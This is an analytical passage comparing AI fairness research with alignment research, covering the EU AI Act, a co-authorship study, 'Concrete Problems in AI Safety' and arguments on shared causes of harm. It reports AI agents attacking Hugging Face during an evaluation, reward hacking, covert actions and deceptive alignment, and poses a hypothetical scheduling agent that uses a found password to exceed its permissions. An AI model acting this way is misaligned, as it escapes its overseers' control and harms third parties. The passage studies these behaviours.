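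Classifying systems by intended use suited those in the bias audits. COMPAS and a program that ranks job applicants would both have been on the high-risk list, and a regulator could have known that before either program produced a score. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. One customer may use it to write birthday cards and another to reject job applicants, so a law based only on intended use hardly applies until somebody builds a product with the model. Chan and colleagues objected in 2023 that the draft law's tiers did not cover the development of agentic systems, which could be dangerous in themselves and also speed up progress in many other fields.

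By then ChatGPT had made the gap obvious, and the lawmakers were already changing the text. The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, kept the tiers and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of these models must document how they built them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, its developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These rules began to apply in August 2025.

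The added chapter changes what the law treats as the source of danger, from a model's use to its capabilities. The preamble lists both harmful bias and unintended problems of control as possible systemic risks. But the threshold is based on the number of operations, which is only a proxy for capability. Better training methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount of computing, so the threshold may miss some dangerous models. The Commission can, however, also designate models on other grounds.

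Rules for frontier models can also have gaps. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". As Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation and injured nobody, so the law did not require a report. Lawmakers had looked beyond classifiers, but they still expected serious harm to come after testing.

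### In defence of the frameworks

Barocas and Selbst wrote their 2016 article on employment law to explain a kind of injustice that already existed and that the courts were badly equipped to deal with, so it would be unfair to judge it by how well it predicted a cyberattack in 2026. Employers still use software to sort applicants, and the distinction between a model that is too good and one that is not good enough remains useful there.

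This defence is weaker for some frameworks than for others. Shelby and colleagues wanted to help developers anticipate harms throughout a product's life, so it is fair to ask which harms their list would have led a developer to miss. They drew on existing research, and search terms such as "allocative harm" and "representational harm" favoured work that already used Crawford's categories. But they also warned that a taxonomy can divert attention from harms it does not contain, and asked users to keep imagining new ones, so a developer who stopped at the end of the list would have been ignoring their advice.

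Some authors foresaw much of what generative AI would bring. Weidinger and colleagues described personalised scams, manipulation through conversation and help with malicious code when these were still largely future risks. Shelby and colleagues included fake sexual images and artists' loss of income. These lists mostly lack cases where the AI agent itself is the attacker. In the 2021 account of cyber risk, somebody asks for the malicious code, whereas OpenAI had not asked for an attack on Hugging Face.

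The oldest framework has held up better than the newer one on the difficulty of tracing harm to its source. Barocas and Selbst argued that discrimination by algorithms is almost always an unintentional, emergent property of their use, which makes its source hard to find and to explain to a court. This also fairly describes the problem investigators had in July 2026, although the damage was of a completely different kind.

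The strongest reply is that the 2026 incidents had institutional causes. People misconfigured Anthropic's tests, and people at OpenAI ran hundreds of agents in an environment that did not contain them. Companies were also competing to release more capable models. Shelby and colleagues would recognise this as an interplay of technology and power. The causes also resemble Suresh and Guttag's deployment bias, where developers evaluate a system on false assumptions about its surroundings. Chan and colleagues insisted that calling software an agent takes no responsibility away from people, and compared the developer to an employer who is liable for negligent hiring. They added that blaming individual developers is not enough if commercial incentives push all of them towards more agentic products.

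Institutional causes explain why the agents had the opportunity to take unsanctioned actions, but not why only some of them did. In AISI's July runs, for example, unsanctioned action was common in one of the seven models and absent in five. A complete account of these incidents needs to cover both the organisation and the model's behaviour, and the older frameworks have a detailed vocabulary only for the organisation.

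### What early writing on agents missed

Researchers who worried about agents from the start anticipated some of this. Chan and colleagues describe a 2016 example in which a system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race. The Hugging Face attack looks like a larger version of the same problem, with agents focusing on the score at the expense of the test's purpose. Chan and colleagues also cite Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and resources, because these help with almost any goal. In 2023 there was little evidence for this. Some language models expressed a wish to gain wealth or avoid shutdown after more reinforcement learning, but Chan and colleagues point out that expressing a wish is different from acting on it.

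The standard examples in this literature usually involved a single agent pursuing a fixed reward, like the boat-racing system or the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The agents of 2026 grew out of language models first trained to predict text, and the most serious incident involved hundreds of them working together. Chan and colleagues had noticed that agents were emerging from language models. They cited AutoGPT and argued that agency could emerge from general improvements without anyone designing it, but they did not claim that systems much more agentic than those already in development would come soon.

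Early safety writing also covered organisations less. Chan and colleagues mention critics who accused parts of the field of relying too heavily on technical solutions and neglecting the structural side of risk. An incident that begins with a misconfigured test supports those critics, because a theorem about what an optimiser will do with an incomplete reward doesn't help decide who should check a contractor's network settings.

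Even Chan and colleagues, who drew on both traditions, expected most of the harm to follow deployment. They noted that auditors typically examine deployed systems, which makes it hard to audit an agent thoroughly before release, and recommended small experiments and simulations in the meantime. They warned that finding no harm in a study does not prove that a system is safe. In 2026, broadly similar tests harmed third parties because the test environments were partly real. AISI's later, fully simulated evaluations of GPT-6 Astra are closer to what Chan and colleagues had proposed.

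## How alignment research cited or ignored the bias cases

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, developed during the same years as the bias audits. Both fields worried about software that does well on the wrong measure, so alignment researchers could have used the audits as evidence. Nobody appears to have published a full count of how often they cited them, but a large study has examined who writes papers with whom. A few prominent texts also show how alignment researchers used the cases, though not how common each use was. Chan and colleagues drew on both fairness research and older writing about dangerous agents, which few papers do.

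### Co-authorship between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "racial bias" and "predictive policing". Many matches were unrelated, so they used a language model to check each match's title and abstract and discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

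Each paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by its total matches. A score of 1 meant safety only, 0 meant ethics only, and anything in between counted as mixed. Each author's score was calculated the same way from all their papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

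Few papers combined the fields, but about half of the authors with more than one paper had matches from both lists. Some of that overlap may come from the choice of terms. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a paper that tests face recognition for racial bias could count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within a group. They describe these ties as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That description can't be quite right, because under it no ties could cross between the two groups. A paper's score counts for each of its co-authors, so a safety-only author and an ethics-only author can never have shared a paper.

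Roytburg and Miller's percentages fit a network sorted into just two groups. If there are 100 ties inside safety, the published rates of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics imply about 36 ties between the groups and 77 inside ethics, so 177 of 213 ties, or 83.1%, stay within a group. They must therefore have put at least some of the mixed authors in one group or the other, but they do not give the rule. Random pairing in such a network would keep only about half the ties within a group, so people tend to write with others who lean the same way, though many have also done some work on the other side.

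A second result needs more caution. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the results table gives this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of collaborators from a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and would exist even if the fields were not divided.

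The study also counted how many pairs of authors were within five ties of each other. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were, compared with 21.5% under random labels, so the divide does make a difference. However, only 15.0% of pairs within ethics were that close, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five ties of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher.

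Co-authorship is also weak evidence of what people read, as Roytburg and Miller accept. An alignment researcher could rely heavily on Gender Shades without working with a fairness researcher. The study leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, where much alignment work appears, and it starts in 2020, after most of the bias cases.

### What "Concrete Problems" left out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016), the field's best-known early agenda, set out five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. It illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The comparisons in the last column below are not from the paper.

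| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Closest bias case |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | None |
| Reward hacking | Cover a mess so that it can no longer see it | Predictive policing, for the feedback loop only |
| Scalable oversight | Rely on cheap signs of a clean office because detailed checks take too long | The health-care program, which predicted cost instead of illness |
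| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet | None |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | The gender classifiers, on darker-skinned women |

The health-care match is loose, because the hospital already had records of illness and could have used them.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues said that they strongly supported work on fairness, and listed it among related problems with six references on building fair classifiers, discrimination in data mining, and hiring by algorithm. None of the paper's 170 references covers the bias cases, mostly because of when it was published. The word-embedding, policing, face and health-care studies had not yet come out, and ProPublica's article on COMPAS was about a month old. But the Google Photos incident was nearly a year old, and three of the six authors worked at Google.

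One example from Amodei and colleagues that comes close to the later audits is an advertising system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which makes them more popular still. They thought developers could catch an obviously broken loop of this kind in testing, or replace the system after a temporary loss of revenue. Such a loop is harder to notice in predictive policing, because it harms residents rather than the police and the new crime records seem to confirm the forecast.

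The other example is a proposed speech recognition experiment. Researchers would train a system on standard recordings and check whether its confidence still matched its accuracy on noisy and accented speech. The proposal came two years before Gender Shades and amounts to disaggregated evaluation.

The audits seem to contradict Amodei and colleagues' claim that systems which only output a recommendation to a person, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to cause harm. COMPAS and the health-care program both only made recommendations. Doctors at the hospital did little to correct the program's scores, so having a person make the final decision gave patients little protection. Amodei and colleagues were right, though, to expect more autonomous systems to be harder to correct, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

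### Bias cases as illustrations

After 2016, some writers on alignment used bias cases to show that a system can do what its designers specified without doing what they wanted. Rudner and Toner used Amazon's résumé tool this way, though most of their other examples came from games and simulations, such as a tic-tac-toe program that won by crashing its opponent's software. They thought developers would usually notice such tricks before release, and that policymakers should worry about slower, subtler faults that might appear only when many people used a system. To illustrate those faults, they needed cases from real companies.

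Amazon's tool is a rather weak example. Amazon's own engineers discovered the problem after several months, and Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how much the company used the tool in practice. The health-care study would have been a better one, because the researchers changed only the label and measured the effect.

Stuart Russell examined a bias case more closely in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He suggested that Google had probably trained its photo software as if every labelling mistake were equally bad, although calling a person a gorilla is far worse than confusing two breeds of terrier. Thousands of labels create millions of possible confusions, too many for anyone to decide in advance how bad each one is. Russell proposed that the software should treat the severity of each mistake as uncertain, so that it could ask its designers which mistakes were worse and leave some pictures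 unlabelled.

This proposal applies an idea from alignment research, uncertainty about the objective, to a bias problem. It would be less crude than Google's block on the label, but it would work only if the software could detect when it might be wrong. Amodei and colleagues had warned that models often assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs, and Google's software had apparently been trained on too few images of dark-skinned people.

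Brian Christian went furthest in connecting the bias cases to alignment research. He opens *The Alignment Problem* (2020) with word embeddings, COMPAS and the boat-racing system that drove in circles for points, and presents them as versions of one problem. The book does not make clear that the researchers behind these examples mostly belonged to separate fields.

### Apollo's framework and the audits it set aside

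Other writers excluded bias from their subject. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research described how auditors might guard against catastrophes caused by frontier systems. They said they would focus on extreme risks and leave aside "nearer term, smaller scale risks (such as bias or fairness)".

Whether bias is small in scale depends on the measure. A biased score is a smaller risk than an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon if the measure is the worst single outcome. But bias is a large risk by the number of people affected, since tools like the hospital's cover an estimated 200 million people a year.

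Some work that left bias out still cited people who had studied it. Sharkey and colleagues cite the survey of audit systems by Raji, Xu and colleagues to support their view that AI companies need external auditors as well as internal ones. Deborah Raji had also led the retest of the Gender Shades classifiers. A citation like this carries an idea from one field to the other, but a co-authorship network would not record it.

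The bias cases could also have illustrated the framework's main recommendation. Sharkey and colleagues use "affordances" for the opportunities a system has to affect the world, such as access to the internet. They recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's affordances, even if the system has not changed. COMPAS is an example, because a judge used it for sentencing, which was not its original purpose. The formula was no more capable, but it now influenced how long people spent in prison. An audit triggered by the new use could have tested whether the score was suitable for sentencing.

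Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* gives reasons to expect external audits to help, including that a company's own auditors may be lenient because they do not want to slow their colleagues down. It also warns that developers may overfit to an audit, so that a system passes without becoming safer. Both are sensible predictions from incentives, and the bias cases had already provided some evidence for them. IBM's own test of its face classifier gave a far lower error rate than the outside audit did, and the debiased word embeddings scored zero on the targeted bias measure but kept most of the gender information.

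More recent writers on frontier audits looked to other industries for models. Brundage and colleagues compare AI with company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains, where outside scrutiny is stricter. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues had recommended a similar oversight board in 2022. Brundage and colleagues list four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They don't name bias in any category, but unintended behaviour includes harm from unreliable performance, so an auditor could reasonably test for bias there.

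Alignment researchers have also applied their methods to bias. Samuel Marks worked on the auditing game in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. He and Adam Karvonen then edited models' internal activations to reduce racial and gender gaps in hiring decisions. Bias was easier to check for than a hidden objective, because the researchers could change the name on a résumé and count the decisions.

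### Raji and Dobbe's reply to "Concrete Problems"

Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers from the ethics side, also examined the alignment agenda. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* compares three of the original paper's five problems with failures of real products. They wrote the paper for a workshop while both were at the AI Now Institute, and its most recent references date from 2020.

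To illustrate the problem of safe exploration, they chose two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck near Williston, Florida, after failing to distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. The technology did fail in both cases, but both companies were collecting data from cars on public roads and could expect the software to make mistakes, so safety depended on whether people would catch them.

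Both cars had a safeguard of the kind alignment researchers recommend. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, which the National Transportation Safety Board blamed on the company's inadequate safety culture. The Tesla driver could override the car at any moment, but he had come to rely on the automation, and the car had no effective way to make sure he was paying attention. Proving that a system will accept an interruption is therefore of little use if the person in charge isn't ready to interrupt it.

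The NTSB could examine how Uber supervised its operators and name that supervision as the cause of a death, whereas METR's 2026 agreement with OpenAI ruled out questions about how well the company's safeguards worked.

Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had tried to develop into an adviser for cancer doctors. The centre invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patients' records, so the system was trained on official guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved a new drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. The guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's advice. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool with real patients.

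The Houston case is a proxy problem, and it fits the original agenda better than Raji and Dobbe suggest. In that agenda, Amodei and colleagues described developers who use a cheaper signal when the real one is too expensive. The obstacle in Houston was legal rather than financial, but the result was similar.

Raji and Dobbe criticized how Amodei and colleagues treated side effects, because companies sometimes know that a product will harm somebody and go ahead because they benefit. The designer of Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot, by contrast, does not want the vase broken. Raji and Dobbe gave the example of Netflix, which released customers' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued by customers over their privacy. They doubted that Netflix would have given way without that legal pressure. They also counted harms from building a system, such as badly paid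 labelling work. Amodei and colleagues had limited their subject to accidents, but calling all of these harms accidents assumes that the designer meant well.

None of the main cases in Raji and Dobbe's reply is a bias audit, although Raji had helped carry out one of the most influential. They come closest when they cite a paper on the ethics of auditing face recognition for one drawback of such systems, the collection of millions of people's faces to train and test them. It would therefore be unfair to blame alignment researchers alone for leaving out the audits.

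*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites both the original agenda and the reply. Dobbe has since criticized the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 in a response titled *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025).

### Venues, objects of study and distrust

Separate publication venues can explain only part of the gap between the two fields. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 77% of the 6,442 papers came from general conferences on machine learning and language processing, where safety and ethics researchers both publish. Another 1,349 papers came from FAccT and AIES, the two specialist conferences for fairness research in the data.

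Distrust is harder to measure. Some ethics researchers believe that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, and some engineers find the recommendations of ethics research too vague to use. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, published a Wired essay titled *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*. Such hostility could easily discourage collaboration, but the network data cannot show that it did, because a lack of joint papers could also mean that the researchers never met.

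Roytburg and Miller think the separation extends to policy. They write that major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, and cite the January 2025 report as an example. This criticism is too harsh, because that report has a section on bias and Raji was one of its many authors.

The best-supported explanation is that the fields study different things, which is the reason alignment researchers themselves gave. Amodei and colleagues were interested in systems that act with growing autonomy, and Sharkey and colleagues in catastrophes from frontier models, and neither description fits a risk score. This is a good reason not to make biased classifiers the main subject of alignment research, but a much weaker reason to overlook what the audits found about auditing, since a company can choose a flattering test for an agent as easily as for a face classifier.

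## Arguments and surveys on whether present and catastrophic harms share causes

Fairness and alignment researchers mostly study different systems, but the harms they worry about could still have causes in common. If so, work on those causes would reduce both kinds of harm. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. The claim that they share causes can mean at least three things:

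- Technical: developers train systems on objectives that leave out part of what people value.
- Knowledge: the systems are too opaque, and the tests too weak, for anyone to find the faults in time.
- Institutional: companies deploy systems under commercial pressure and seldom have to answer for the results.

Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others. A useful way to test each claim is to imagine that its proposed cause no longer existed and ask which harms would remain.

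### Dung's argument from current systems

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, makes a detailed case for the technical claim. His argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with some competence in many areas and an advantage over people in strategically important ones. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some current systems are misaligned, because they pursue goals their designers do not want.
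2. In these cases misalignment was hard to predict and remedy, sometimes hard to detect, and occurred under several training methods. Some degree of it seems to be the default result of machine learning.
3. Greater capability makes much of this worse. A more capable system can find more ways to exploit its reward, and people find its work harder to check.
4. Aligning AGI will therefore probably be harder than aligning current systems, and failure would do more damage.

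His current examples are the boat-racing system that drove in circles for points and the ChatGPT of early 2023, which confidently stated falsehoods and could be led by users to write racist text. He has to show that these systems did not simply lack ability, since a weak chess program that loses still has winning as its goal. He gives three signs: the desired behaviour was no harder than what the systems did, less capable systems sometimes behaved better, and a small change to ChatGPT's instructions could bring out a better answer, so the model must already have had the ability.

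Dung does not discuss the bias audits, but his distinction fits them well. The gender classifiers resemble the weak chess program. The health-care program is closer to misalignment, because changing only its label made its results much fairer. It counts as misalignment only because Dung defines goals loosely, so that a system has a goal if describing it that way helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour.

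A program with a goal in that thin sense may not tend to protect itself, but the most alarming part of the argument depends on it doing so. Dung names two risks that he thinks arise only with AGI. One is that the system resists correction, because it can achieve almost any goal better if nobody shuts it down. The other is deceptive alignment, in which the system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. The bias audits provide no evidence of either risk. The covert actions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are closer to such evidence, but they fall far short of a plan to take power.

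He also offers two reasons for optimism. More capable systems may generalise better from human feedback, and misaligned systems tend to be less useful, which gives companies a reason not to deploy them. The bias cases weaken the second reason. A program that predicted costs accurately was useful to its customers, health systems that wanted to save money, even though it passed over some patients.

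### Kasirzadeh's accumulative path

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, connects present and catastrophic harms differently. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Most writing on AI describes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, had already suggested ways that existing systems could affect existential risks from other sources.

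The accumulative argument has three premises: AI can do local damage to institutions, markets and public trust; these are so closely linked that damage to one can spread to the others and grow; and a system weakened in this way can reach a threshold at which a modest shock causes permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh concludes that some ethical and social harms could together become existential, and that governments should therefore monitor how they interact.

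Her illustration is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and fake material has made public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

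One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that shocks are irreversible. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. She accepts that the hypothesis needs simulations and better monitoring, but sees its complexity as more realistic than the story of a single machine with a simple goal. Without that work, the scenario shows only that such a path is conceivable, not how likely it is.

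Kasirzadeh's argument is about what harms lead to, so it does not establish that they share a cause. A drought and a banking crisis can make each other worse even if they began for unrelated reasons. Bias also plays only a small part in her 2040 scenario, as discriminatory profiling within a wider loss of rights, and she notes that not all social risks have existential implications. Without biased scores, people in the scenario might trust institutions a little more, but the power grids would still be open to attack.

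### Common management and common methods

Organisations already manage very different risks together by estimating how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) argue that people could therefore manage bias and extinction risk within one framework, with effort in proportion to each risk. They compare AI to a chemical company that faces both spills and a long-term threat to its whole business, where competent executives would plan for both. A company or government can also decide to tolerate a risk for now, so recognising that extinction is possible does not commit anyone to spending heavily to prevent it.

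In their tentative chart, a runaway AI that causes extinction has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias has an extremely high likelihood and a lower impact. But people disagree about how likely extinction is. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance means eight. The framework makes the disagreement easier to see, but both sides could fill in the chart without coming any closer to agreement.

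In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety is a branch of ordinary technological safety, open to people who doubt predictions of extinction. They reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through searches that ended in November 2023, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers in data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that dealt directly with existential risk. Their premises are that most of this research tackles problems of current systems and that its methods resemble those of older fields such as aviation safety.

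This is a reasonable case for a broad field, although the search probably affected the proportions. It included every form of the word "robust", which statisticians use for methods that cope with noisy data, and it left out online forums and most preprints. The argument does not require present and catastrophic harms to share a cause, and shared methods are weak evidence that they do, since doctors use blood tests to look for both infections and cancer.

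### What catastrophic misalignment needs and bias does not

A biased score requires no planning or concealment, and no goal except in Dung's thin sense. Arguments for catastrophic misalignment usually depend on much more. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the danger to four conditions: people build superintelligent systems, those systems pursue large-scale goals, the goals conflict with human intentions and values, and people lose control of the future as a result. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also thinks the most likely "rogue" AIs are ones that act to achieve goals.

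Evidence that developers choose poor objectives bears mainly on the third condition. Suppose someone gives the four conditions probabilities of 50%, 40%, 50% and 30%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Their product is a 3% chance of catastrophe. If the health-care study persuaded this person to raise the third probability to 75%, the total would rise to 4.5%. That is a large relative increase, but the study is not evidence for the other three probabilities, and anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would still put the chance of catastrophe at zero.

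Remedies can be just as separate. A better label would have helped the hospital's Black patients, and a sealed test environment might have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face, but neither remedy would have solved the other problem.

The accumulative path does not require these four conditions, so this objection does not apply to Kasirzadeh's argument. However, the argument relies on other assumptions about how societies collapse, and the bias audits do not support those either.

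### Injustice that nobody specified by mistake

Some ethics researchers would reject the technical claim even for present harms, because calling an injustice a specification error assumes that the designer meant well but wrote down the wrong objective. Raji and Dobbe's objection to the language of accidents applies here too, since some companies knowingly release harmful products. An employer whose hiring model is "too good", in Barocas and Selbst's sense, may also have got exactly the prediction it wanted.

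Sætra and Danaher describe a more general version of this view, in which AI risk is a matter of politics and power, and even choosing which risks to measure favours certain people. On this view, the important questions are who gets to decide what a system is for and who can challenge it, and improving the system's objective cannot answer them.

Dung defines alignment as agreement between a system and its designers. He separates it from the larger problem of making AI beneficial, because a perfectly aligned system could do great harm for a malicious designer. If an employer wants to hire as few women as possible and its software helps it do so, the software is aligned on Dung's definition even though the result is unjust.

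A defender of the technical claim could reply that "what people value" should include what the rejected women value. The claim would then cover almost every injustice, but only because it would be true by definition. It would also leave open whose values should take priority when an employer and an applicant disagree. The narrower claim, which fits the health-care program but not deliberate discrimination, is more useful.

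### A hiring score and an agent that exceeds its permissions

A hypothetical company shows what happens when each supposed cause is removed. The company ranks job applicants with a model trained on past ratings by managers who underrated women. It also uses an AI agent trained to book as many interviews as possible. The agent is allowed to read managers' calendars but not change them. One busy week, it finds a password in a shared file, logs in as a manager and cancels other meetings to make room for interviews.

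| Change | Hiring score | Scheduling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Train on a better objective | The gap shrinks if the new measure is fair to women | Breaks fewer of the rules that training checks |
| Test thoroughly before use | Reveals the gap | May reveal the break-in, if the test includes a full calendar and a loose password |
| Make the company liable for harm | Gives it a reason to fix or drop the score | Gives it a reason to restrict and monitor the agent |
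| Remove the password | No effect | Prevents this break-in |

A poor objective contributed to both failures, so the technical claim has some merit. But correcting the objective helps more with the score than with the agent. If the company penalises the unauthorised changes it detects, the agent may learn to respect permissions, or it may learn only to avoid detection. It could also learn a rule that works for calendars but fails for other kinds of access. The score has no such alternatives because it can only reproduce patterns in its training data.

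Ignorance is a different kind of cause. It explains why a company fails to fix faults that it would have fixed had it known about them. Even perfect test results would not change either system, and the harm would continue unless somebody acted on the results. This applies to both the score and the agent, although the agent can be harder to test if it recognizes that it is being evaluated.

Both faults can arise without commercial pressure. Managers at a public agency can underrate women too, and the models in the Countdown-Code experiments learned to cheat without any commercial product involved. But commercial pressure and weak accountability can lead organizations to deploy faulty systems before anyone has checked them. Liability would therefore reduce harm from both systems even if their faults had nothing else in common. It would help less if a company could not find the agent's fault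 however hard it tried, or if the damage were too large for any company to pay for.

### The distraction argument

If the causes are mostly separate, present and catastrophic harms may compete for attention. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics called the statement a distraction. Sætra and Danaher report that Ryan Calo said people should spend their time on privacy, bias and environmental effects, which are already happening, and that Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson saw the statement as an attempt to interfere with regulation.

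The argument assumes that the supply of money, expertise and political attention is roughly fixed, and that talk of extinction takes a share that would otherwise have gone to present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in one version, which holds that such talk increases hype and investment and so draws attention away from real harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rapid development that followed made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk had increased investment, that would not show that anyone neglected present harms.

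*Nature* made the critics' case in a 2023 editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That answers anyone who thinks present harms make future ones unimportant, but it does not answer Riedl, whose point was about limited resources. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to focus on accountability rather than speculation about AGI.

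Lawmakers can address both present and catastrophic harms in one law, as the EU did in its AI Act, but the Act gives little indication of how regulators will divide their staff between the two.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the distraction argument holds for public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey company Prolific and balanced for gender and ideology. The first study had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans, with nobody taking part in more than one.

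Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

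The table gives the effect of the existential headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not reported | +0.12 (0.22) |
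| Likelihood of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risks but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate ones. In the third study, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

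The only result that suggests distraction is the second study's fall of 0.42 points, which narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold after adjustment. The larger third study did not replicate it. That study's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42 but not a small one.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also cast doubt on how strongly extinction stories affect the public. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when a message is about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wanted to find messages that would mobilise people, which is a different question from whether one concern displaces another.

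Neither study can show how governments and foundations divide money. Survey participants can raise one rating without lowering another, but if a committee with $10 million gives $2 million to research on catastrophic risk, only $8 million remains for everything else, including work on bias. Participants also read five headlines, whereas officials and funders may spend years among people who constantly discuss one kind of risk.

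In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also treats the experiments as evidence about individuals, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas have made documented harms less visible.

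Grant records would be better evidence. A researcher could compare funders that took up extinction risk after 2023 with similar funders that did not, and check whether their spending on bias and other present harms fell. The comparison would have to include total budgets, because a new concern can bring in new money. It would miss people who changed subject without changing funder, so the researcher would have to check their publications too.
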